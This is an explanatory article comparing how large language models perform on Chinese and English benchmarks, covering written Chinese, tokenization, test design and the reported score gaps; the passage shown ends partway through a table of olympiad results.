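# Whether large language models perform differently in Chinese and English, and why

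## What is being compared when a model is tested in Chinese and in English?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to predict how a text continues from a very large body of text, which lets it answer questions, translate and write. Researchers measure its abilities with benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. The same model often scores differently on Chinese and English benchmarks of the same kind. Some people attribute the difference to the Chinese language itself, which has ambiguous words, no spaces between words and two sets of characters. Others attribute it to the model's training text, the culture that the questions assume, or faults in the tests. Judging between these explanations takes some knowledge of written Chinese and of how researchers make a test in two languages.

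### Written Chinese in one sentence

The sentence 老师给了她六本书 means "The teacher gave her six books." Word by word, it runs:

| Simplified | 老师 | 给 | 了 | 她 | 六 | 本 | 书 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 老師 | 給 | 了 | 她 | 六 | 本 | 書 |
| Pronunciation | lǎoshī | gěi | le | tā | liù | běn | shū |
| Meaning | teacher | give | (completed) | she, her | six | (volume) | book |

There are eight characters and seven words here. Each character stands for one syllable and usually one unit of meaning, and a word has one or more characters. Two-character words make up about 73.6% of the vocabulary, according to a count cited in *Unveiling the intensity–ambiguity relationships among affective and lexico-semantic variables in Chinese characters* (Cheng, Tse and colleagues, 2025). Many of the most common words are shorter, which is why six of the seven above have a single character. The meaning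 of a longer word is not always clear from its characters. For example, 东西 ("thing") combines "east" and "west".

Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so nothing marks where 老师 ends and 给 begins. Readers work out the boundaries from experience, and *Effects of Spacing on Sentence Reading in Chinese* notes that they sometimes disagree. For example, 跳舞 ("to dance") can be read as one word or as two ("jump" and "dance").

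Chinese words also rarely change form, and a word's class depends mostly on its context, as Huang, Tsang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Morphosemantic activation of opaque Chinese words in sentence comprehension*. The verb 给 can mean "give", "gives" or "gave", and the particle 了 shows that the giving is complete. The noun 书 can mean "book" or "books", so only the number six shows that there is more than one. The measure word 本 goes between the number and the noun. Chinese has no articles, so 老师 can mean "the teacher" or "a teacher".

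The table's top two rows show the two standard character sets. Mainland China and Singapore use simplified characters, while Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau use traditional ones. Three of the eight characters in this sentence differ, which is close to the general rate. Simplification altered about a third of traditional characters and in some cases merged two into one, according to *Semantic ambiguity effects on traditional Chinese character naming* (Chang and Lee, 2017).

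### Three kinds of ambiguity

Polysemy means that one word has several related meanings. English "paper" can mean a material or a journal article. Chinese 头 means "head", but in 头版 ("front page") it means "front". A homograph is one written form that stands for words with unrelated meanings, such as English "bark" (the sound a dog makes or the covering of a tree) or Chinese 花 ("flower" or "to spend").

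Polysemy and homographs are not always easy to separate, because a single character can show both kinds of ambiguity. Chang and Lee's list of uses for 花 includes "flower", "in bloom" and "multicoloured", which are plainly related, as well as the unrelated "to spend money".

Human readers respond differently to a character's unrelated meanings and its related senses. Huang and Lee (2018), in *Number of Meanings and Number of Senses*, asked 25 native speakers to decide whether two-character strings were real words. When the first character had few senses, unrelated meanings slowed the average response from 637 to 660 milliseconds. When it had several unrelated meanings, having more related senses shortened the average response from 660 to 608 milliseconds. Models may behave differently, but these results are a good reason to distrust any study that counts "ambiguous words" as a single class.

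The Chinese words 权利 ("rights") and 权力 ("power") are homophones, both pronounced quánlì. Such pairs are common because Mandarin has only about 1,300 distinct syllables, counting tones, while the official general table has 8,105 characters, as Zheng and Zhou (2026) point out in *What If Chinese Were Latinized?*. But the two words are written with different characters, so homophones confuse a listener far more than a program that processes ordinary written text.

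### Tokens

A language model works on tokens, which a separate program called the tokenizer makes by cutting up the text. A token may be a word, a character, several characters or a fragment of a character's code. The GPT and Llama model families use byte-level byte-pair encoding, which *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) describes. This method starts from the 256 possible values of a byte, the unit in which computers store text. It finds the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text, joins that pair into a new token, and repeats. If the sample contains enough Chinese, a common word such as 老师 will probably end up as one token, while a rare character may stay in pieces. An English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character usually takes three, but Chinese needs fewer characters. The example sentence takes 24 bytes in Chinese and 30 in English translation. The number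 of tokens therefore depends heavily on the tokenizer. Zheng and Zhou trained one on Chinese Wikipedia and got about 313 tokens per line on other text from the same encyclopedia, while the tokenizer of Qwen-7B, a Chinese-developed model, needed about 415. Token counts matter because a model can take in only a limited number of tokens at a time and each one requires computation, as *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) notes of multilingual models in general.

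### Four ways to build a bilingual test

The simplest way to compare a model's performance in Chinese and English is to translate an existing test. For MGSM, a widely used arithmetic benchmark, translators put 250 school-level word problems from an English collection into other languages, including Chinese. Translation keeps the story, numbers and right answer the same, but the wording may not be equally natural in both languages. It also carries over foreign content, such as the original names, currency and units in MGSM. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that leaving English units in a translated problem inflates scores. In some subjects, even the right answer can vary by country, and the paper gives the example of medicine, where the recommended drug may differ by region.

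Researchers can also write a template and have a program generate questions from it. A template might read "The teacher gave [name] [n] books and she lent out [m]; how many does she have left?", with the answer n − m and the condition that m is no larger than n. Once a translator has translated the template into Chinese, the program can keep filling both versions with new names and numbers, which makes it harder for a model to succeed by memorising published questions.

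Enevoldsen and colleagues built 100 templates in each of 15 languages, including Chinese, and drew 20 problems from each template, 30,000 in all. Native speakers translated the templates with the help of language models and adapted currencies, units and cultural references. The design keeps the reasoning and arithmetic the same across languages but deliberately lets the wording vary. The team ran a strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 20 versions of every problem and checked by hand every template it failed on. They found that one English question, which asked how much more likely one dice result was than another, had two defensible answers, 200 percent and 25 percentage points.

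*MGSM-Pro* (2026), by contrast, changes only the names and numbers in its templates, which a model translated and native speakers reviewed. *Multilingual Reasoning Gym* (2026) extends the template approach to a range of reasoning tasks in 13 languages besides English, but it had to leave out tasks that depend on English, because templates work only for tasks that can be translated.

The gap between two languages could grow or shrink by a few points when researchers replace fixed questions with newly generated ones. Across 705 model-language pairs, Enevoldsen and colleagues found that accuracy was 3.14 points lower on generated problems than on the originals. The drop was 1.7 points in English and 5.5 in Russian, with wide margins of error for individual languages.

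Another approach is to have separate teams write tests of the same kind. *Global PIQA* (2025), a commonsense benchmark in more than 100 languages, uses both designs. One part has the same questions in every language, and the other has sets that separate groups built themselves. When teams write separately, the task is still the same, and so is the format if they follow common rules. Each team can choose situations that its own speakers would recognise. However, no question has a counterpart in the other language, and one team may write easier questions.

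Some tests use native material, which was originally written in the language being tested. A researcher might compare a model's scores on questions from the gaokao, China's university entrance examination, with its scores on an American school examination. The Chinese is then certain to be natural, and the content is what Chinese pupils learn. But the two exams share little beyond the subject and perhaps the school level. It is often more useful to compare the model with pupils who took the same exam, since their marks show how hard it was for them.

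Translated tests and template tests are parallel tests, because their Chinese and English versions contain the same questions. Tests written by separate teams and tests collected from native material are separately built tests.

### The performance gap

The performance gap is one model's English score minus its Chinese score, in percentage points. A model that gets 90% in English and 84% in Chinese has a gap of 6 points. The gap is negative if a model does better in Chinese.

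In *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025), "language performance gap" instead means the difference between a model's scores in its best and worst languages. This figure is never negative and doesn't show which language is ahead. It can also vary so much between tests that it means little unless the test is named. Among languages with plentiful text, such as English, Spanish and French, the model Qwen3-8B had a gap of 3 points on a reading test, 14.4 on MGSM and 31 on a test of following instructions.

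English is not always the best language either. On the parallel part of *Global PIQA*, it was the best language for only one of seven commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 did best in Peruvian Spanish and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Finnish. Those top scores were between 92% and 100%, so a few questions may decide which language comes first. But *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) cites similar cases on other tasks, including a study of 26 languages in which models were generally better at finding information in long texts in Polish, Russian and the Romance languages than in English.

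### What a gap is supposed to answer

People who quote a performance gap usually want to know one of these things, and often do not make clear which:

- Does the model do the same task equally well in Chinese and in English?
- Does it serve Chinese users as well as English-speaking users on the tasks they bring to it?
- Does some property of the Chinese language cause a difference?

Suppose the scores of 90% in English and 84% in Chinese come from translated arithmetic problems. If the translation is good and the sample is large enough, the scores show that the model is worse at these problems in Chinese.

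American arithmetic problems translated into Chinese show almost nothing about how well a model serves Chinese users. Someone in Chengdu may want help with a tenancy contract, a school essay or a joke in a family chat, and the translated problems test none of these. A model could do equally well at arithmetic in both languages and still be poor at Chinese contracts. It could also do badly on the translated problems and well on local questions, if its developers had trained it on a lot of Chinese writing. Only material that resembles what users bring can settle how well a model serves them. This favours material originally written in Chinese and tests written by Chinese teams, though these designs are the weakest for comparing the two languages.

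The cause of the 6-point gap is even harder to find. The same gap would appear if the model had learned from less Chinese text, if the translator had written clumsily, if the scoring program had mishandled Chinese answers, or if the model had misinterpreted ambiguous words. To show that homographs cause the gap, a researcher would have to change only the homographs, for example by asking the same Chinese question once with an ambiguous word and once with a clear substitute.

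Published work does not always separate measured scores from their proposed causes. *DiscoX* (2025), a test of translating specialist texts, found that models scored higher from Chinese into English than from English into Chinese. The paper attributes this to scarcer high-quality Chinese training text, model designs centred on English, and the complexity of Chinese itself. The scores alone cannot show how much each factor contributes. However, the difference between directions was 34.8 points for DeepSeek-V3 and only 7.2 for Doubao-1.6-T. Chinese is equally complex for both models, so its complexity cannot by itself explain why one difference is almost five times the other.

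A more careful design can narrow down the possible causes of a difference. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026) compared how much models repeated themselves when debating the same 30 motions in Chinese and in English. It then measured repetition again after translating the Chinese debates into English and, as a control, translating the English debates into Chinese and back. Translation removed most of the difference, which suggests that this part came from the surface language or from the software that measured similarity between arguments. A smaller difference remained under all three versions of that software. It could have come from the models' initial training, later training, tokenization or the conventions of Chinese debate, which the experiment could not separate.

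## Do models score lower in Chinese when the questions are the same?

Models usually score lower in Chinese, but the size of the gap depends on how hard the test is. On ordinary exam questions, the strongest recent models score almost the same in both languages. The gap is much larger on long puzzles, and a few models do better in Chinese on particular tasks. These results come from tests that ask the same questions in both languages, so different questions can't explain the gaps, but faulty translation could.

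### Exam questions

The most recent figures are in Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a web page for developers using its Claude models. As of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 99.6% of its English score in simplified Chinese, and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 97.7%. Both scores are from Global-MMLU, which extends the English test MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) to 42 languages. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects.

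In October 2025, Anthropic was reporting lower percentages for its models of that time, from 96.7% for Claude Opus 4 to 90.9% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

| Model | Date of figures | Chinese score as % of English score | Extra errors in Chinese if English is 90% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 99.6 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 99.3 | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | November 2026 | 98.5 | 14% |
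| Claude Haiku 5.5 | November 2026 | 97.7 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | October 2025 | 96.7 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | October 2025 | 95.9 | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | October 2025 | 90.9 | 82% |

The newer models are probably better at Chinese, but the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable. The 2025 figures come from a version of MMLU that was professionally translated into 14 languages, so the Chinese wording is different. The 2026 models also ran at their highest thinking setting, which controls how much reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Anthropic left out questions that its safety filters blocked or that a model did not answer, and these made up as much as 1.7% of the questions for a single score. Fable 5.2's Chinese score is only 0.4% below its English score, so the omissions could have created that gap or hidden a larger one.

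The thinking setting may narrow the gap between Claude's Chinese and English scores. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, found that thinking helped two of Google's Gemini models apply their English abilities in other languages. On most tests, the models also thought 15–20% longer when the question was not in English. Someone who uses Claude in Chinese at a faster setting may therefore see a larger gap than Anthropic reports.

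In Anthropic's figures, Haiku 5.5 has the same ratio, 97.7%, in Chinese, French and Italian, and a slightly lower one in German. French has an alphabet and puts spaces between words, so the features peculiar to written Chinese can't explain the gap in French. Whatever does explain it may also account for the gap in Chinese. The older Haiku 3.5 reached 95.3% in French but only 90.9% in Chinese. That model may have had extra difficulty with Chinese, though a shortage of Chinese training text could explain this as easily as the language itself.

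### Ratios of scores and ratios of errors

A model whose Chinese score is 97.7% of its English score can still make noticeably more mistakes in Chinese. Anthropic does not give the English scores, so suppose that Haiku 5.5 answers 90% of the questions correctly in English. Its Chinese score would then be 97.7% of 90%, or 87.9%, which is 2.1 points lower. The model would get 12.1% of the questions wrong in Chinese and 10% wrong in English, or about 21% more errors in Chinese.

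If E is the English score and r is the ratio of the Chinese score to the English one, both written as fractions, then:

extra errors = (1 − r) × E / (1 − E)

The same ratio therefore implies a different increase in errors depending on the model's English score. A ratio of 97.7% means about 3% more errors in Chinese for a model that scores 60% in English, but 44% more for one that scores 95%. The table above assumes an English score of 90% for every model, which is certainly wrong for some of them, so its last column only shows how much the choice of measure matters.

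The ratio of errors is more useful to someone who has to catch a model's mistakes, but it becomes unstable when scores approach 100%. If a model misses two questions out of 1,000 in English and four in Chinese, it makes twice as many errors in Chinese, but a difference of two questions is too small to support a conclusion.

### Physics problems written in Chinese

Most parallel tests start in English, so translation may degrade the Chinese version. For *PHYSELITE*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) started in Chinese instead. They collected 11,586 olympiad-level physics problems from the training materials of prize-winning Chinese secondary-school students, produced an English version of each, and gave both versions to 18 models.

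Every model except Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored higher in English. This was true even of other Chinese-developed models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2-Thinking.

Awkward Chinese wording cannot easily explain this result, because the problems were originally written in Chinese. The translation could still have made the English version easier by clarifying vague phrases or adding information, but the team found no translation errors when it rechecked 800 randomly chosen problems sentence by sentence. Models evidently do not always do better in the language the questions were written in.

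The size of the gap is less clear because the published scores are averages across the two languages. The best model, Grok-4.2, averaged 33.7%, compared with 48.5% for students with olympiad training. Some models scored so low that their gaps must be small. Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 1.7%, so its Chinese and English scores can differ by at most 3.4 points.

The mistakes also differed between the languages. Three of the 18 models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, acted as judges. They split each solution into steps and marked each step as correct, partly correct (the right idea, but with a slip or a missing condition) or wrong. Among the steps with errors, the share marked partly correct was higher in Chinese than in English for all 18 models, by up to 12 percentage points.

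If the models had mainly misread the Chinese problems, more of their steps would probably have been completely wrong. But the pattern could also arise because the problems that a model solves in English and fails in Chinese are borderline for it in both languages. Near misses contain many partly correct steps, whatever caused them.

### Puzzles at 20 levels of difficulty

Jain, Jyothi and colleagues (2026), in *XLGoBench*, built a test whose difficulty they could raise until every model failed. It has five kinds of puzzle:

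- **Trades:** A merchant makes a series of trades, each of which multiplies the merchant's wealth by one number and adds another. The trades appear out of order, and the model must work out the final wealth.
- **Rooms:** Each key leads from one room to another. Given a starting room and a sequence of keys, the model must name the final room.
- **Rooms with chance:** Each key can lead to either of two rooms, with stated probabilities. The model must name the eight most likely final rooms after 15 keys.
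- **Friends:** The model receives a list of friendships and must find the shortest chain of friends between two people.
- **Ranking:** The model receives a list of match results and must rank all the players by strength.

A program generates the puzzles from about five templates for each kind of puzzle. Native speakers checked the templates in Chinese and five other languages. People and rooms have codes such as A1234 because the spelling of real names can vary. A line of the friends puzzle might read "A1234 and B5678 are friends" in English and "A1234和B5678是朋友" in Chinese.

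The rules and answer-format instructions stayed in English in every version. Earlier work had found that models follow instructions less well in other languages, and the team did not want to measure that weakness. A "Chinese" puzzle is therefore a long Chinese description inside English instructions, so the test would not detect any trouble a model has with Chinese instructions.

For each kind of puzzle, the researchers chose 20 levels of complexity, measured by features such as the number of trades or friendships. Accuracy in English was close to 100% at the lowest level and close to zero at the highest. They generated 50 questions per level and used the same ones in every language, so each model gave 1,000 answers per puzzle in each language. A program marked the answers.

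The team then fitted a smooth curve to the results in each language:

f(c) = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here f(c) is the accuracy at complexity c, Γ is the gamma function and γ is its lower incomplete form. The fraction falls from 1 to 0 in an S-shape as c grows. The team fitted two numbers for each language, r and q, which are related to the model's error rate on an elementary step and the number of plausible wrong tokens at each step.

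Finally, Jain and colleagues found the complexity at which the English and Chinese curves were furthest apart and subtracted the Chinese accuracy from the English accuracy there. They call the result the signed maximum divergence. For Gemini 3 Flash on the rooms puzzle, the curves were furthest apart at about 700 rooms, where accuracy was 81.6% in English and 53.2% in Chinese, a divergence of 28.4 points.

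The table shows this largest gap for each model and puzzle, with the gap in average accuracy across all complexity levels in brackets. Positive numbers mean the model scored higher in English, and an asterisk means the largest gap was statistically significant.

| Puzzle | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemma 4 31B | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trades | −1.8 (−0.5) | 8.4 (1.5) | −5.4 (−1.7) | 9.2 (2.1) |
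| Rooms | 28.4* (11.1) | 20.0* (2.5) | 1.1 (−0.2) | 6.2 (0.5) |
| Rooms with chance | −8.5 (−1.9) | 11.0* (2.6) | 7.6 (1.9) | 3.4 (1.9) |
| Friends | 12.5* (6.6) | −5.0 (−1.3) | 5.3 (1.0) | −25.5* (−12.4) |
| Ranking | 25.0* (5.7) | 16.5* (5.0) | 6.3 (2.1) | 1.9 (0.8) |

Six of the 20 results significantly favour English, all from the two Gemini models. One favours Chinese. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 25 points higher on the friends puzzle in Chinese than in English. The other 13 show no significant difference. Other languages also show gaps with English. On the rooms puzzle, Gemini 3 Flash had a smaller gap in Chinese than in any of the other five languages, including Arabic (29.7 points) and Hindi (53.5 points), which both put spaces between words.

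Taking the maximum exaggerates small gaps, because chance would make the two fitted curves differ somewhere even if a model were equally good in both languages. The averages in brackets are much smaller. Over the five puzzles, they come to 4.2 points for Gemini 3 Flash, 2.1 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 0.6 for Gemma 4 31B and −1.4 for GLM-5.1. But averages can understate a gap, because they include levels so easy or so hard that the model scores about the same in any language.

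Bad translation seemed unlikely to explain the gaps that Jain and colleagues found, because the models solved nearly all of the simplest puzzles in every language. The team also checked the translations using the two Gemini models. For each puzzle with a significant gap, they translated the template from the model's worst language back into English and tested the model again near the point of the largest gap. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from its accuracy on the original English. However, the worst language was always Telugu, Hindi or Arabic, so the Chinese templates never went through this check and depend on the native speakers' review.

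The team also tested whether models do worse in some languages because they think less in them. For each model and puzzle, it ranked the six languages by thinking length and by gap, then compared the two rankings. Only two of the 20 correlations were significant, both for GLM-5.1, and the team concluded that thinking length does not explain the gaps. But the test is weak, because with only six languages a correlation has to be almost perfect to be significant, and 14 of the 20 correlations linked longer thinking to smaller gaps.

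Another possible cause is that the same puzzle can take more tokens in one language than in another. GLM-5.1's token counts varied widely between languages, but its score gaps were not especially large. The team calls this observation preliminary.

Most of the models, including GLM-5.1, reasoned in English while quoting pieces of the original puzzle. Switching between English reasoning and a long Chinese text may itself cause errors. A model could avoid this by first translating the whole puzzle into English, but none did so consistently.

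### Why gaps shrink on easy tests and return on hard ones

A small difference in reliability can produce almost any gap, depending on the length of the task. Suppose that a model makes a mistake on 0.1% of reasoning steps in English and 0.2% in Chinese, and that one mistake ruins the answer. These are its scores on tasks of different lengths:

| Steps in the task | English score | Chinese score | Gap in points |
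|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 98.0% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 81.9% | 8.6 |
| 700 | 49.6% | 24.6% | 25.0 |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.7 |

The model's error rate per step is always twice as high in Chinese, but as the number of steps grows, the gap in scores rises from 1 point to 25 and then falls back to 1. On the ten-step task, the ratio of errors is more revealing than the ratio of scores, because the model gets about twice as many answers wrong in Chinese even though its Chinese score is 99% of its English score. Real tasks are messier because models can notice and correct mistakes, but XLGoBench also found gaps only at intermediate levels of complexity.

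A test is saturated when the best models answer nearly everything correctly, so their scores no longer distinguish them. Global-MMLU may be close to that point for the newest models. Fable 5.2 handles such questions about equally well in both languages, with a ratio of 99.6%, but this may not hold for a task with hundreds of steps.

Weak models can also have small gaps, because their English scores are so low that they have little room to fall. Bajpai and colleagues tested models on a short version of MMLU-ProX, a parallel test with 588 questions in each of 29 languages, including Chinese. On average, Google's small Gemma 3 1B model scored 2.7 points lower in other languages than in English, while the much larger Gemma 3 27B scored 6.4 points lower. The smaller model was no better in the other languages, but it got very few questions right even in English.

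To separate the two effects, the team asked each question ten times in each language and compared the success rates. They then fitted a straight line through zero to predict a question's success rate in other languages from its success rate in English. The slope is the score, and a score of 1 means the model does as well in other languages as in English. The 1B model scored 0.58 and the 27B model scored 0.77. If the 27B model gets a question right eight times out of ten in English, it would be expected to get it right about six times out of ten in another language.

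Newer models do much better by this measure. The median slope rose from 0.75 for older models to 0.93 for newer ones on MMLU-ProX, and from 0.90 to 0.97 on a corrected version of MGSM, the arithmetic test. Bajpai and colleagues call both tests "nearly solved" in this respect, but acknowledge that some models may have seen the questions in training, which could make their performance look more even across languages than it is. Their figures combine all the languages other than English, so the slope for Chinese alone could be higher or lower.

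In the same study, a different script seemed to interfere with recalling facts more than with reasoning. On MMLU-ProX, the average slope was 0.79 for languages that share the Latin alphabet with English and 0.81 for languages in other scripts. On the arithmetic test, the two groups were also within a point of each other. A large difference appeared only on ECLeKTic, which tests recall of facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in a single language. Models did much worse on it when the question was in a different script from the article. However, Chinese is only one of many languages in these averages.

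Gaps are larger again on tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) compares agents' performance in English and ten other languages. With three attempts allowed at each task, it reports a gap of 9.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 8.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap for Opus 4.7 was 14.0 points with a single attempt and 17.5 points when all three attempts had to succeed. The model could often complete the task in another language, but less reliably. These results show that gaps can return on harder work, but they are also averages over languages and don't give a figure for Chinese.

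### Differences between models

The gap can also vary widely between models on the same test. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight Claude and GPT models on 100 questions meant to be easy for people but likely to draw hasty answers from models. One asks whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. Tang wrote the questions in English and translated them into Chinese, adapting cultural references where necessary. The models averaged 66.6% in English and 64.0% in Chinese.

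| Model | English | Chinese | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with extended thinking | 74.0% | 65.7% | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 39.7% | 32.3% | 7.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3% | 69.7% | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 73.0% | 3.7 |
| GPT-4o | 39.7% | 37.0% | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking | 80.3% | 80.0% | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 70.7% | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 83.3% | −6.0 |

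The highest score in either language came from Claude Opus 4.6 answering in Chinese. Tang suggests that Chinese phrasing may disrupt shortcuts the model learned from English text, but the evidence for this is thin. With extended thinking, the same model scored almost the same in both languages, while GPT-5.4 went from having no gap to having the largest.

The test is also small. Tang describes ten runs per question, but the results count only 300 answers per model, or three per question. Opus 4.6 got 18 more answers right in Chinese than in English. Six questions could account for that difference, if the model got them right every time in Chinese and wrong every time in English.

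Larger models do not reliably have smaller gaps. For *BenchMAX*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) translated ten tasks from English into 16 languages, including Chinese, and had native speakers correct almost all of the translations. The tasks included mathematics, science, programming and following instructions. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are out of date, but the comparison between sizes is still informative. In most model families, the larger model had a smaller average gap than the smaller one on only slightly more than half of the tasks. Google's Gemma 2 9B had smaller gaps than Gemma 2 27B on most tasks. Chinese was among the stronger languages, and models consistently did better in it than in Telugu, Swahili or Bengali.

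The team's measure of the gap counts a language as zero whenever a model does better in it than in English. If a model were 4 points worse in Chinese than in English and 4 points better in Korean, its average gap across the two languages would be 2 points rather than zero. This matters because models sometimes do better in another language than in English, as Qwen2.5 did on the science questions in Korean.

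Huang and colleagues also checked whether models got the same questions right in different languages. In most tasks, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-V3 had the same result, right or wrong, in English and the other language on more than 75% of the questions. Overall scores could still miss many differences. If a model had equal scores in English and Chinese and its results matched on 80% of the questions, it would get 10% right only in English and another 10% right only in Chinese.

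## What can be learned when the Chinese and English tests are different datasets?

A single model's scores on different Chinese and English questions cannot show which language it handles better. If the Chinese score is lower, the model may be worse at Chinese, or the Chinese questions may be harder. Such tests can still show how models differ, because every model answers the same two sets of questions.

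### Ability and difficulty

In the simplest account of a test, a model's score in a language is its ability in that language minus the subset difficulty, which is how hard that language's questions are:

score = ability − difficulty

The performance gap is then:

gap = (English ability − Chinese ability) + (Chinese difficulty − English difficulty)

Suppose that a model scores 70% in English and 64% in Chinese. Each row of this table would produce the same gap of 6 points:

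| English ability − Chinese ability | Chinese difficulty − English difficulty | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| −4 | 10 | 6 |

In the last row, the model is better at Chinese even though its Chinese score is lower. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because the scores fit several explanations equally well and more data of the same kind does not help. Thousands of extra questions would measure the 6-point gap more precisely, but would not show how much of it comes from the model's ability and how much from the difficulty of the tests. Testing another model does not solve the problem either, because it adds two unknown abilities along with the two new scores.

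Parallel tests largely avoid the problem, but separately built tests, including the spoken-dialogue benchmark C3, do not.

### Charts in Chinese and English

*ChartArena* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models turn pictures of charts into data. The benchmark has 2,400 charts of eight types, with 150 of each type in each language. Most came from web image searches, and annotators photographed or drew more for categories that had too few. The Chinese charts are therefore not translations of the English ones.

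For charts with numbers, a program breaks the model's answer into triples, each with a category, a heading and a value, such as "Beijing, sales, 310". It counts the triples that match the correct answer and divides by the number of distinct triples in the model's answer and the correct answer combined, which gives a similarity between 0 and 1. The benchmark score is the percentage of charts that reach a similarity threshold, averaged over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

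Most general-purpose models scored higher on the Chinese charts. To find out why, the team compared the complexity of the two sets by counting triples in numeric charts and nodes or connections in flowcharts and mind maps. In the table below, "Chinese lead" is the performance gap with its sign reversed, averaged over general-purpose models.

| Chart type | Complexity of Chinese charts relative to English | Chinese lead in points |
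|---|---|---|
| Bar | −53.9% | 25.8 |
| Combination | −49.4% | 32.2 |
| Box plot | −11.9% | 3.8 |
| Radar | −5.0% | 25.0 |
| Pie | −4.0% | 2.2 |
| Line | +3.2% | 21.5 |
| Flowchart | +18.3% | −7.2 |
| Mind map | +30.9% | −13.0 |

Chinese bar charts had less than half as many triples as English ones, and models scored much higher on the Chinese charts. Chinese mind maps had more nodes than English ones, and models scored lower on them. Across the eight types, the correlation between complexity and the Chinese lead is −0.80, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Peng and colleagues conclude that the difference between languages is "largely an artifact of the difficulty asymmetry".

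That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. With only eight data points, the usual 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.96 to −0.22. The correlation also depends heavily on the contrast between numeric charts and diagrams. Among the six numeric types alone, it is about −0.56, which could easily arise by chance.

Complexity may explain much of the Chinese lead on bar and combination charts, but something else must explain it on line and radar charts. The complexity of line, pie and radar charts differs by no more than 5% between the languages, but the Chinese lead is 21.5 points for line charts, 2.2 for pie charts and 25.0 for radar charts. A straight line fitted to all eight chart types would put Chinese about 7 points ahead on charts of equal complexity.

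One possibility is that more of the Chinese charts print their values. A model only has to read a number printed beside a point, but it has to estimate the value of an unlabelled point from the axis. Counting triples does not distinguish reading from estimating.

The scoring may also favour short Chinese labels. The program accepts a triple if its value is within 10% of the correct one and the category and heading together are fewer than five character edits away from the correct text. The labels 北京 ("Beijing") and 销量 ("sales") have four characters in total, so a model could get every character wrong and still match. The English labels have 12 letters, and the model would need to get at least eight right. For flowcharts and mind maps, the program measures errors as a proportion of the text, so short labels have no such advantage.

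### What two models show together

Subtracting one model's gap from another's removes any difference in difficulty between the Chinese and English datasets that affects both models equally. On ChartArena, GPT-5 had a gap of −0.2 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a gap of −14.0. Gemini's gap therefore favors Chinese by 13.8 points more than GPT-5's does.

This figure does not mean that Gemini is better at Chinese than at English. It means that Gemini's lead over GPT-5 is 13.8 points larger on the Chinese charts. The scores for separate chart types show where the extra lead comes from:

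| Charts | GPT-5, English | GPT-5, Chinese | Gemini 3.1 Pro, English | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 45.6 | 45.8 | 59.2 | 73.2 |
| Bar | 35.1 | 52.3 | 57.9 | 78.7 |
| Line | 48.1 | 65.1 | 67.0 | 85.3 |
| Flowchart | 58.1 | 35.3 | 65.6 | 63.1 |
| Mind map | 76.6 | 33.5 | 86.8 | 85.2 |

On bar and line charts, both models did better in Chinese by similar amounts. On mind maps, GPT-5 scored 43.1 points lower in Chinese than in English, and Gemini only 1.6 points lower. The Chinese mind maps have more nodes, but this is unlikely to explain GPT-5's lower score, since Gemini scored almost as well on the same maps as on the English ones.

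Mind maps and flowcharts consist mostly of text, so GPT-5 may have trouble reading Chinese characters in images. The tolerance for short labels could hide this weakness on bar and line charts. This explanation fits the scores, but testing it would require giving GPT-5 the same Chinese text outside an image.

Comparing gaps also assumes that a point means the same thing everywhere on the scale. A model that rises from 50% to 60% gains more points than one that rises from 90% to 95%, but it cuts its errors by only a fifth, while the other halves them. Here, the exact size of the result, 13.8 points, depends on the scale, but its direction does not, because GPT-5's overall score barely changed while Gemini's rose substantially.

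### Olympiad problems from 2024

*OlympicArena* (2024) is a benchmark of 11,163 problems from 62 academic competitions, with 7,054 in English and 4,109 in Chinese. In *OlympicArena Medal Ranks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave its test questions to 15 models. These models are now old, but their scores are a good example of what separately built Chinese and English tests can show.

| Model | English | Chinese | Gap in points |
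|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 34.6% | 9.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.1% | 32.8% | 10.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.6% | 29.3% | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 27.4% | 17.1% | 10.3 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 21.3% | 21.5% | −0.2 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | 17.4% | 19.0% | −1.6 |

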